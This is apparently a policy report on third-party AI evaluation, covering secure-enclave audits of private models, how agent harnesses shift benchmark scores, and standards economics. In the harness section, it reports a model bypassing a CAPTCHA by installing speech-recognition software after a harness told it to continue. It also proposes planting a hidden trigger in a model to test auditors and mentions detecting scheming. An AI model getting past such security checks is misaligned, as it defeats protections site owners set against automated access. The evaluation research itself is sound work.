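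However, controlled egress conflicts with private tests. If the developer's staff read every result before it leaves, they learn something about the evaluator's questions, and otherwise they have to trust automatic rules. The two sides could agree in advance that a test may release, say, 100 rounded numbers. That would suit a well-defined test but not exploratory research, in which the evaluator browses activations without knowing what to look for.

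The paper also describes three deployment arrangements that distribute trust differently, so that more developers might take part. It considers the underlying enclave technology ready for production, but the instrumentation layer, which would be the common interface, is still a design that has to be built and validated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly finds a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in use.

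### Pour Demain's trial with an open model

Alejandro Tlaie, then at Pour Demain, tested whether existing software could do part of this job. He used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from UK AISI that copies activations from a running model. He tested it on GLM-5.1, a publicly downloadable model with about 744 billion parameters. The model ran inside an enclave, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs in confidential-computing mode.

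McCann-Sayles and Verma published the results in June 2026 for Tinfoil, which sells the platform that Pour Demain used. They report that confidential computing slowed GLM-5.1 by 33 to 38% with vllm-lens attached. However, their table gives 33.4% for GLM-5.1, and the 38.3% figure and the times in seconds seem to come from another, unnamed model.

| Setup | Confidential computing off | Confidential computing on | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
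| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM with CUDA Graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM without CUDA Graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| vllm-lens, without CUDA Graphs | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Most of the slowdown came from vllm-lens turning off a feature called CUDA Graphs. Producing one token takes hundreds of GPU operations, and the GPU needs instructions from the machine's main processor to run them. vLLM, a common program for running language models, normally uses CUDA Graphs to record the whole sequence once and replay it with a single instruction per token. But vllm-lens copies activations with small pieces of Python code, which a replayed recording skips, so it has to send each operation separately.

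Confidential computing encrypts the traffic between the processor and the GPU, while the GPU runs at nearly full speed. CUDA Graphs keep the number of messages to encrypt small, and turning them off raises it to hundreds per token. In the table, confidential computing added 0.049 seconds with CUDA Graphs and 0.525 seconds without, nearly 11 times as much. Removing vllm-lens while leaving CUDA Graphs off barely changed the slowdown. NVIDIA describes the same effect on its newer Blackwell Ultra chips, so Tinfoil isn't the only source for this explanation, although NVIDIA, like Tinfoil, has a commercial interest.

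The 33 to 38% figure understates how much slower a deep test is, because both runs it compares were already slow. The run with vllm-lens and confidential computing took almost five times as long as ordinary use on an unprotected machine (2.168 seconds instead of 0.445). About two-thirds of the extra time came from turning off CUDA Graphs, which vllm-lens would require on any machine. If an ordinary test cost an evaluator $1,000 in computing, the deep confidential version would cost about $4,900. Many organisations could afford that, and the cost might fall considerably if vllm-lens turned off CUDA Graphs only for the layers it inspects, which McCann-Sayles and Verma leave for future work.

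The trial also demonstrated Pour Demain's access controls, but the published figures are about speed and don't show how much an evaluator could have learned about a secret model by misusing the signals. OpenMined, where Tlaie has led work on AI audits since September, therefore goes too far in concluding that the obstacle to deep audits is "no longer physics or economics" but institutional design.

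### The double-blind pilot

OpenMined has taken part in two trials in which the model and the test came from different organisations. In one, in 2024, Anthropic provided the model and UK AISI provided the evaluation code. The model was GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, which OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes as a stand-in for Anthropic's own. The questions came from a public biology dataset called CAMEL. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took less than two hours once the files were in the enclave, and that each side could approve or deny the computations. Because the model and questions were already public, the trial tested the procedure without putting either side's secrets at risk.

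In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which both sides had real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as a way to stop models from seeing test questions in advance. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models.

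AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary Google model, with unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered hazards such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context. Both tests used Google Cloud's enclave service, Confidential Space, and OpenMined's PySyft software. The procedure is as follows:

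1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special privileges.
2. Each party uses PySyft to request the signed record of the enclave's software.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, the parties can exchange mock versions of the model or benchmark to develop against.
4. Each party uploads its files and code, with any secret passages of code redacted. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the redacted passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
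5. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they chose.

In AVERI's test, its staff decrypted and judged the model's answers. According to OpenMined, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or responses.

Google and AVERI didn't fully carry out the fourth step. Gemini relied on proprietary software, and Trask and colleagues judged that replacing it with open-source components would take too much engineering for the project. AVERI therefore accepted some code that it couldn't inspect or check against the approved list. Google has given no reason to suspect that this code leaked anything, but AVERI had to trust Google on this.

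Trask and colleagues took the often-quoted computing overhead of less than 5% from a 2023 NVIDIA article and reported no measurement of their own. They also published no test scores and no attempt to measure leakage.

| | Anthropic and UK AISI, 2024 | Pour Demain, 2026 | Google and partners, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | GPT-2, public | GLM-5.1, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, private |
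| Test material | Five rows of a public dataset | Not described | Private prompts |
| What the evaluator could see | Answers | Activations | Answers |
| Hardware | NVIDIA H100 | Eight NVIDIA H200s | One NVIDIA H100 |

Google's pilot showed that outsiders can run private prompts on a developer's private weights. The pilot used Flash-Lite, a lightweight model, and did not include activations, steering or any other white-box test. Pour Demain examined the internals of a very large model, but that model's weights were public. Nobody appears to have published a white-box test of a proprietary flagship model in an enclave.

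Model size is part of the difficulty. A machine with eight H200s has about 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough for GLM-5.1's weights at one byte per parameter. A model with two trillion parameters would need at least two such machines, with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues list larger clusters as the next step.

### Whom each side has to trust

An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer don't collude against them. This is a reasonable assumption for most customers, because a cloud company has little reason to attack them. But in the double-blind pilot, Google both developed the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators were trying to keep their prompts secret from the company that owned the machines.

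Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this means evaluators have to trust Google more. They add that outsiders can't reproduce individual builds of Confidential Space's operating system, although its source code is open and an outside party has validated the build process. An evaluator can therefore confirm which build the enclave is running but can't rebuild it from the source code to check that the two match.

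France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), concluded that confidential computing is a significant extra layer of defence but is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. This conflicts with OpenMined's description of an enclave as "locked even against the person who owns the machine".

How much this matters depends on the threat. A developer might log prompts by mistake and later train a model on them. An enclave protects well against such accidents, which are probably the main danger for an ordinary benchmark. A government testing a model with classified questions would have to take a deliberate attack much more seriously.

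Moving the enclave to another company's machines changes who has to worry:

| Who runs the machines | Risk to the evaluator's tests | Risk to the developer's weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | The developer could attack the enclave | The weights stay on its own machines, so the main risk is what the evaluator takes out |
| An independent cloud company | The operator could attack the enclave but has less reason to | The developer has to rely on the enclave to protect its weights from the operator |
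| The evaluator | The tests stay on its own machines | The evaluator could attack the enclave |

A developer with its own cloud will probably prefer the first arrangement, while evaluators have good reason to prefer the second. A common interface could support both, as long as someone other than the developer can verify the attestation.

Even with an independent cloud, both sides have to trust the chip manufacturer. A review by the security company CENSUS found that outsiders couldn't verify some of the firmware in confidential GPUs. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem for enclaves in AI governance.

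Software mistakes are another risk. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of an enclave system that Meta built to process encrypted messages. The auditors found several vulnerabilities that compromised the system's privacy, and Meta fixed them. With a common interface, developers could share the cost of such audits, and small companies would benefit from audits they couldn't afford alone. But if every developer used the same code, a single undiscovered flaw could expose all of their models. Several independent implementations of one specification would reduce that danger but require more engineering.

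### Other clouds and chips

The basic idea can also work on systems other than Google's. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that ran safety benchmarks in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and would publish the signed results in a public registry. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists enclave products from Intel, AMD, ARM, IBM and the large cloud companies. An evaluator checking attestations from all of them would currently have to use several systems.

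ANSSI has asked providers to collaborate on open protocols for attestation and for delivering secret keys to an enclave. Such protocols would be useful well beyond AI evaluation. Gloria Z argues that AI companies already have commercial reasons to solve such problems, because they want to offer customers private AI services. Evaluators might therefore get this part of a common interface without persuading developers to build it.

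The chips that run the models are a harder problem, because every trial described above whose GPUs are known used NVIDIA's. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reports that Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, and that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. That may have changed, because Gloria Z reported in June 2026 that Google had mentioned enclave support for TPUs in its design for private AI. A developer could move its model to NVIDIA hardware for the test, but that would take engineering time, and the evaluator would be testing a somewhat different system from the one customers use.

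The software also differs, since vllm-lens works with vLLM and Google ran Flash-Lite on its own Model Server. If a standard required vllm-lens, a small developer that already used vLLM would have little to do, while Google would have to adapt its own software. This is the opposite of the usual worry that a technical standard will suit the largest companies. The standard could still hurt a small developer that used unusual chips or had written its own software.

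A better standard would specify the signals and let developers choose their own tools for providing them. For example, it could require every developer to provide the activations after a chosen layer, in a fixed format, to code inside the enclave. Each developer could then write its own implementation, but the fixed cost of doing so would burden small developers most.

### A pilot across several developers

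OpenMined and Pour Demain planned to use an event in November to propose a European pilot with an evaluator, a governance partner and a frontier developer. The pilot could show whether a deep test of a private flagship model is possible, but with only one developer it couldn't show whether the same interface works with others.

A more informative pilot would run the same evaluation-awareness test at three or more developers, including a small one, on NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. Each developer would also run the same open-weight model as a control, and its scores should agree across developers apart from small rounding differences. A larger difference would point to a fault in the interface or the hardware.

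The organisers should also check whether the permitted signals are useful. They could train a hidden trigger into a copy of the control model and ask evaluators to find it. Some evaluators would get only the model's answers, while others would get the interface as well. If both groups did equally well, the interface would not be worth providing for that kind of test. The pilot should also include early checkpoints to help detect scheming, as Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) recommends.

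To measure leakage, one team of security researchers would play a dishonest evaluator and try to recover random numbers hidden in a model's weights. Another would play a dishonest developer with full control of the machines and try to read the evaluator's prompts. For each attack, the organisers would report:

leakage = secret data recovered ÷ secret data planted

If 60 independent attempts at one kind of attack all failed, that attack's true success rate would probably be below 5%, since an attack that works 5% of the time would fail 60 times in a row only about 4.6% of the time. A different kind of attack that nobody had tried could still work.

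Each developer would also record how many person-weeks it needed to implement the interface. If the small developer needed about as many as the largest, public funding for a shared implementation might be justified. Serious leakage on only one type of chip would be the hardest result to act on. A standard could exclude that chip until its manufacturer fixed the problem, but developers that depended on the chip might then have to rent machines from a competitor to have their models evaluated.

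## Does a shared test setup measure different models fairly?

Even if developers agreed on every signal in an interface, the software an evaluator uses to run the test could still produce results that favour some of them. The best-known shared software is probably Inspect, an open-source framework that UK AISI released in 2024 and now develops with Meridian Labs.

### One task, two models

The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* divides a test into three parts, and a fourth component connects it to a model:

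- The dataset contains the questions or tasks, usually with an ideal answer or guidance for grading.
- The solver produces the answer. It can be a single request to the model or an agent that uses tools over many turns.
- The scorer grades the answer, for example by comparing text or asking a model to judge it.
- The model adapter, which Inspect calls a provider, translates requests for a particular developer's API.

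With Inspect, an evaluator can run a task on an OpenAI model, then run it on an Anthropic model by changing the model's name in the command. Inspect has adapters for more than 20 providers and over 200 ready-made tests. Evaluators could share a free translation library instead of agreeing on a standard, and Inspect already provides much of what that library would for ordinary prompts and answers.

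Two models can run the same task under different conditions. One of Inspect's scorers has the tested model grade its own answers by default, so the two models would have different graders. Evaluators can fix this by naming one grader for both. Other settings are harder to make neutral. An example in Inspect's documentation stops an agent after 30 messages, which could penalise a model that works in many small steps.

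Inspect can also run OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI as agents inside a test. Evaluators can therefore share a framework for datasets, scoring and logs while using a different harness for each model.

### METR's move to Inspect

METR's own account is the clearest evidence that Inspect has been adopted outside the institute. In January 2026, METR (2026) released new time horizon estimates after moving to Inspect from Vivaria, a framework it had built in 2023. It changed its task suite at the same time, from 170 tasks to 228. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, but these changes can't be attributed to the software because the tasks changed too.

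METR also ran the old tasks on both frameworks with five models, which comes closer to isolating the effect:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

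The models kept the same order after METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect, and most of the changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. But GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria, and METR suspects that Vivaria's prompts and other parts of its harness suited them slightly better. Both are OpenAI models, while none of the three Anthropic models showed a significant difference. Five models are too few to conclude that the move favoured one company. The gap also nearly disappeared on the new tasks, where o3 had a time horizon of 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect.

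### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A much larger harness effect appeared on September 3, 2026, when ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 games, published two sets of scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long conversation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results, among others (costs rounded to the nearest $100):

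| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Even with reasoning effort set to none, the Provider Adapter run scored 34 points higher than the best Standard run. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between developers, and the Provider Adapter score as a measure of what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

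OpenAI gave the 99.9% figure in its launch announcement, and news coverage widely compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage did the same. The two scores are 92.1 points apart. The models differ by 54.9 points on the Standard harness, and the other 37.2 points, about 40% of the gap, came from changing the harness.

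OpenAI has a reasonable technical objection to the Standard harness. It trains its models to keep their reasoning, and customers use them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. In July, OpenAI reported that retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. Premature standardisation on a simpler harness would have left out both features.

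But OpenAI also recommended that people comparing models rely on tests that use these settings, which it offers through its own Responses API. ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. This hardly matters for a puzzle game, but an evaluator testing for deception would also need the raw chain of thought.

### What the score is supposed to show

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) offers a sensible way to choose between the two harnesses. To compare models under controlled conditions, evaluators keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same and use either one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance. To find out the most a model can do, they use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have. OpenAI calls this strong elicitation.

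Tests of dangerous capabilities usually need strong elicitation, because a criminal could use a stronger harness than the common one. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on a cyberattack test, a model with Astra's two scores would need them on the tuned harness but not on the common one.

Token budgets can have a similar effect. According to OpenAI, UK AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even that score was a lower bound on what the model could do.

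Equal budgets are also hard to define. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several harnesses in *Finding the Right Fit*. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line tasks, Astra cost $4.66 per task on a harness called PI and $19.94 on DeepSeek Harness. Claude Opus 5 cost $20.28 on PI. On PI, a limit of $10 per task would not interrupt a typical Astra run but would probably cut off many of Claude's. A limit in tokens or hours could affect the models differently, so a standard would have to specify which kind of limit applies.

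### Codex as a baseline

OpenAI asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex. It reasons that customers are likely to use the models through Codex, and that a stripped-down harness might miss abilities those customers would find.

The evidence partly supports this. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) measures how well models improve harnesses, and on one of its tasks both GPT models did clearly better in Codex. But across 20 model-task pairs, models did better with a shared harness in 11 and with their developer's own in nine. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Astra never got its highest score with Codex. On Terminal-Bench 4, Astra solved 35 of 63 tasks with Codex and 38 with PI. Testing OpenAI models with Codex is therefore a reasonable minimum, but evaluators who used only Codex could underestimate the models.

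The request also gives OpenAI some influence over its own evaluation. OpenAI maintains Codex, trains models that work well with it, and can change it between evaluations. Evaluators can limit this influence by using a fixed version, since Codex CLI is open source, and by also running their own harness.

A harness that suits OpenAI's models helps its sales when the test is a public leaderboard. But on a test of dangerous capabilities, a higher score could bring restrictions, so a self-interested developer would prefer a harness that performed badly. Asking evaluators to use a harness at least as strong as Codex goes against that interest, because they remain free to use a stronger one.

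Another of the playbook's suggestions, a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different developers, deserves more suspicion. OpenAI gives Codex CLI as an example, so its competitors' models would run on software that OpenAI controls. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) shows how much this might lower their scores, using Anthropic's Claude Code as the shared harness. The average score was 0.019 higher for GPT-5.5 and 0.055 higher for Kimi K2.7 Code in their own developers' harnesses than in Claude Code. The three models ranked in the same order either way, so the disadvantage was modest.

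### Do rankings change?

Li and colleagues found a larger effect. These are the numbers of Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that each model solved, out of 63:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 31 | 35 |

Claude led by five tasks on OpenHands and lost on every other harness, but the final count included only one run of each task per model. If the runs are independent, chance would typically move the gap between the models by five or six tasks, so Claude's lead may be due to chance. The gap changed by 24 tasks between OpenHands and PI, about three times the typical error for that change, which is hard to explain by chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of harness affects these models differently, but weaker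 evidence that their ranking really reverses.

Small design choices in a harness can greatly affect a model's score. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can use up the whole run. Astra usually sets its own limits. OpenHands stops a model that keeps repeating the same failed action, which ended 48 runs by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi solved 18 Terminal-Bench tasks with openJiuwen and only seven with OpenHands. If a standards body that didn't include Moonshot had chosen OpenHands as the common harness, Kimi would have scored less than half of what it did with openJiuwen.

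Developers of weaker models, who are trying to catch up, may generally be hurt more by a common harness, but the evidence is tentative. Among the ten models in *Harness-Bench* (2026), those with lower average scores had results that varied more between harnesses on one measure of success, but not on another.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, provide the best evidence that a shared setup can measure different models fairly. Their software connects 22 agents to more than 80 benchmarks through adapters, as in the earlier worked example. They ran eight models three times on 54 benchmarks, testing each model with both a common harness and its developer's own. The range of differences between models was 5.2 times as wide as the range between harnesses. But the models ranged from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, which makes the differences between models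 look large. A harness could still change the order of two leading models that are nearly equal.

Adding more tasks doesn't solve this. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks and estimated how reliably they rank models. Their formula for one benchmark is, in simplified notation:

reliability = M ÷ (M + T/t + H/h + e/(t × h))

M is the variation in scores from lasting differences between models. T comes from models suiting particular tasks, H from models suiting particular harnesses, and e from everything else. The benchmark uses t tasks and h harnesses. Suppose M and H are both 1, T is 2 and e is 3:

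| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per model | Reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.48 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.77 |

Adding three harnesses improves the reliability of model rankings far more than adding 4,950 tasks. In the real data, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. Agreement between harnesses on model rankings ranged from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another, so a single harness may be fair for some tests and badly misleading for others. Rankings of complete systems (a model together with its harness) were much more reliable, at 0.935 or higher.

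Harnesses can also change how a model behaves. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, Astra met a CAPTCHA, a check meant to keep automated programs out, and asked the user to complete it. Two harnesses ended the run there. Another harness, openJiuwen, automatically sent a message instructing the model to continue. After the second such message, Astra installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version and finished the task. Depending on the harness, a safety evaluator might have reported that the model was cautious or that it bypasses security checks. OpenAI's playbook does not settle how to choose a harness for this kind of test.

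### Standardising only the report

A looser standard would let evaluators choose any harness but require them to describe it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues for this, citing Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a software benchmark with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. That difference is larger than the gains of two to four points that papers often present as meaningful progress.

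*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reports on tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It covers the exact model version, active safeguards, elicitation methods, number of runs and results under alternative conditions. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent third party, which confirms this in the report. The checklist comes with a three-page template, so a small developer could use it at little cost, and it doesn't favour anyone's API. But it grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test could pass.

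Published results often omit much of this information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects published results, including results from Inspect, and flags what they omit. Among roughly 100,000 results for 5,816 models, 96.5% of model-benchmark-metric combinations lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so readers usually had no other party's score to check against. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

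The system flags missing generation and prompt settings, but those settings wouldn't reveal that a harness has no time limit on commands. A reporting standard for agents would also need to cover harness details like this, or require evaluators to publish the harness code. Even complete reporting doesn't always prevent mistaken comparisons. ARC Prize clearly labelled both of Astra's scores, but journalists still compared the wrong ones.

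### An experiment with equal budgets

Li and colleagues tested general computer work and didn't match budgets. Shi and colleagues included CyberGym, a test of cyber capabilities, but tried only one common harness. A better experiment would test six models, including two from small developers, for dangerous capabilities. Each model would run on three common harnesses and one tuned by its developer. The developers would submit their harnesses before seeing the tasks. Every run would have the same dollar limit, and the organisers would also record tokens and time.

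With 63 tasks, the typical error in the gap between two models is nearly nine percentage points. Reducing it to three would take about 550 tasks. Testing six models on four harnesses would then take 13,200 runs, or $132,000 at $10 each. This is affordable, since Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on computing, although doing every run three times would roughly triple the cost. The International Network would be well placed to organise the work because, according to the UK AI Security Institute, its members plan to work on best practice for testing agents.

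The organisers would count how many of the 15 pairs formed by the six models changed order by more than chance could explain, and how many models crossed a danger threshold only with the tuned harness. If almost no pairs changed order, a standard could safely fix one common harness for comparisons, though evaluators would still need tuned harnesses for any model that crossed the threshold only with one. If many pairs changed order, a standard should require results from several harnesses and let evaluators add their own. If the changes mostly hurt the small developers' models, a single common harness would give the leading companies an advantage even if the interface cost nothing.

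## Who gains when a standard is open and when one company controls it?

Whoever maintains a common interface decides when to change its default harness, which signals are mandatory and whose format the next version is based on. Economists have studied similar decisions since the 1980s, mostly in computing and telecommunications. Their results help explain why a leading company may refuse a shared standard and why an industry may keep a bad one.

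### Why a leader may refuse compatibility

A product has network effects if it becomes more valuable to each buyer as more people buy compatible products (Gandal, 2002, *Compatibility, Standardization, and Network Effects*). For example, each new telephone subscriber gives existing subscribers another person to call. The effect can also be indirect. A computer that many people own is more valuable to each owner because programmers write more software for it.

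Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled companies that can choose whether to make their products compatible. A buyer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is what the product is worth to that buyer on its own and v(y) is the extra value of a network with y users. The products are otherwise identical and, in the simplest version, cost nothing to make. Buyers predict the size of each network before they buy, and in equilibrium their predictions come true. A company can then charge:

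price = A + v(y) − z

A is the highest r of any buyer, and z is the total number of units that all companies sell.

Suppose A is $100, a network of 100 users adds $100 to the product's value, and a network of 140 users adds $110. If everyone expects the leader to dominate and the products are incompatible, the leader sells 100 units at $100 each. A newcomer with no network could charge only 100 + 0 − 100 = $0, so it stays out of the market. If the products are compatible, the two companies share a network of 140 users and each sells 70 units at $70.

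| | Incompatible | Compatible | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's profit | $10,000 | $4,900 | −$5,100 |
| Newcomer's profit | $0 | $4,900 | +$4,900 |
| Buyers' gain after paying the price | $5,000 | $9,800 | +$4,800 |
| Total | $15,000 | $19,600 | +$4,600 |

The leader would refuse compatibility, although it adds $4,600 in total. The newcomer couldn't pay the leader enough to agree, because it gains $200 less than the leader loses. Katz and Shapiro conclude more generally that companies with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when society would benefit, while companies with small networks tend to favour it.

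The leader can veto a standard because it needs everyone's agreement, but one company can build an adapter alone. Berg (1988) calls similar devices "gateway technologies". In the example, the newcomer would be willing to spend up to $4,900 on an adapter. If the adapter cost $4,700, the newcomer would gain $200 by building it, but society would lose $100, because much of the newcomer's profit would come at the leader's expense. Katz and Shapiro add that the leader may go to court to block an adapter.

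Economists disagree about whether governments should promote compatibility. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, find that dominant companies often profit from incompatibility, and they favour "thoughtfully pro-compatibility" policy. Vanberg (2005), in *Network Externalities and Interconnection Incentives*, expects competitors to balance compatibility against variety on their own, and concludes that government requirements won't do better.

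### When an industry keeps a worse standard

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether the benefits of a shared standard can trap an industry when a better one is available. They found that this can't happen if all companies have the same preferences and full information. The last company to choose will switch if everyone else has. The company before it knows this, so it switches too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier company, back to the first.

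Companies get stuck on an old interface when they are unsure about each other, as in the earlier example of 18 organisations. Talking to each other helps if they want the same thing but can make the problem worse if they don't.

In Farrell and Saloner (1986), *Installed Base and Compatibility*, early adopters in a slow transition bear a disproportionate share of the temporary costs, which can delay a good change. An industry can also switch too readily and strand the users of the old technology, and a temporary price cut can keep a competitor out permanently. Similarly, if a large developer offered free computing and engineering help to evaluators who adopted its format, their software might still depend on that format long after the offer ended.

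### How evaluation differs

Buyers in these models want a product that works well, but the buyer of an evaluation is often the developer being tested, which may prefer a weak evaluation. Evaluators who want deep access often pay nothing for it, so they have little bargaining power.

Unanimous support from developers is weak evidence that an evaluation interface is good. Six AI developers could all profit from an interface that never returned log-probabilities, while the public learned less about their models. In Katz and Shapiro's model, if compatibility has only fixed costs, any industry-wide standard that raises the companies' combined profits also benefits society, but that result need not hold for evaluation interfaces.

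The leader also has less reason to refuse a common interface than a telephone company has to keep its network closed. Opening a telephone network lets customers move to a competitor and still call their friends, but an evaluation interface doesn't make it easier for customers to switch. The leader mainly loses the advantage of having evaluators adapt their software to its models first. Large developers may therefore accept a common interface fairly easily but argue about its contents, as happened with several earlier standards.

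### TCP/IP against OSI

TCP/IP is a pair of protocols that connects computers across the internet. IP sends packets of data to the right address, and TCP checks that they all arrive. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn designed TCP/IP in the 1970s with American military funding. In the late 1970s, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on a more ambitious alternative called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Many governments and computer makers supported OSI, partly to avoid depending on network technology that IBM controlled. From 1990, the US government required federal agencies to specify OSI when they bought new networks.

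By then TCP/IP had been in daily use for years. The Defense Department had moved its ARPANET network to TCP/IP in January 1983, and the University of California, Berkeley, included working code for it in its version of the Unix operating system later that year. In 1989 Berkeley released the networking code under a licence that let anyone reuse it. OSI's committees had settled some of their disagreements by adding options, including five classes of transport protocol, so two products could both conform to the standard and still fail to exchange data. The internet's standards group required two independent implementations that worked together before a specification could advance beyond its first stage.

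The number of computers on the internet passed 100,000 in 1989 and one million in 1992. The US government dropped its OSI requirement in 1995. IBM and Digital Equipment lost much of the control that their private protocols had given them over customers' networks, while Cisco, founded in 1984, grew quickly by selling routers to connect them. The open standard let Cisco overtake the old leaders, but it didn't stop Cisco from becoming dominant itself, with most of the router market by the late 1990s.

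Public money paid for much of TCP/IP, so its success wasn't simply a victory of the market over government. Its advantage was that free, working code was available before the competing committees had finished. A publicly funded framework such as Inspect could play a similar role in evaluation, but only for signals that developers already provide.

### GSM and its patents

European telephone authorities began work on GSM, a digital mobile phone standard, in 1982, and the first commercial network opened in Finland in 1991. Operators could combine equipment from different manufacturers, and by the early 2000s roughly 70% of the world's digital mobile subscribers used GSM.

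Anyone could read the GSM specification, but a manufacturer also needed licences for the essential patents, which every conforming product had to use. The operators tried to make suppliers license these patents on generous terms. Motorola, which held the most, resisted and preferred to exchange licences with Siemens, Alcatel, Nokia and Ericsson. In 1996 these five companies supplied an estimated 85% of the GSM equipment market.

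Exchanges like these put newcomers at a disadvantage. If ten patent owners each charge 1.5% of a phone's price, a newcomer with no patents pays 15%, while a company that exchanges licences with all ten pays nothing. *Intellectual property rights, strategic technology agreements and market structure* (Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen, 2002) examines how patents and alliances shaped the GSM market. Patents probably helped the leaders, but large equipment makers also had long relationships with national telephone companies, so it is hard to know how concentrated the market would have been without the patents.

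An evaluation interface could face the same problem if it relied on patented methods for inspecting models or running secure enclaves. Its contributors could agree to license their own patents for free, but that agreement wouldn't bind a patent owner outside the group.

### OpenDocument against Office Open XML

In 2005 OASIS, a standards consortium, approved OpenDocument, a format for text documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The format came from OpenOffice, a free competitor to Microsoft Office, and ISO approved it in 2006. Massachusetts had decided to require open formats for state documents. This threatened Microsoft, whose software had more than 90% of the market. Microsoft took its own format, Office Open XML, to the industry group Ecma, which approved a specification of about 6,000 pages in December 2006 and sent it to ISO for fast-track approval.

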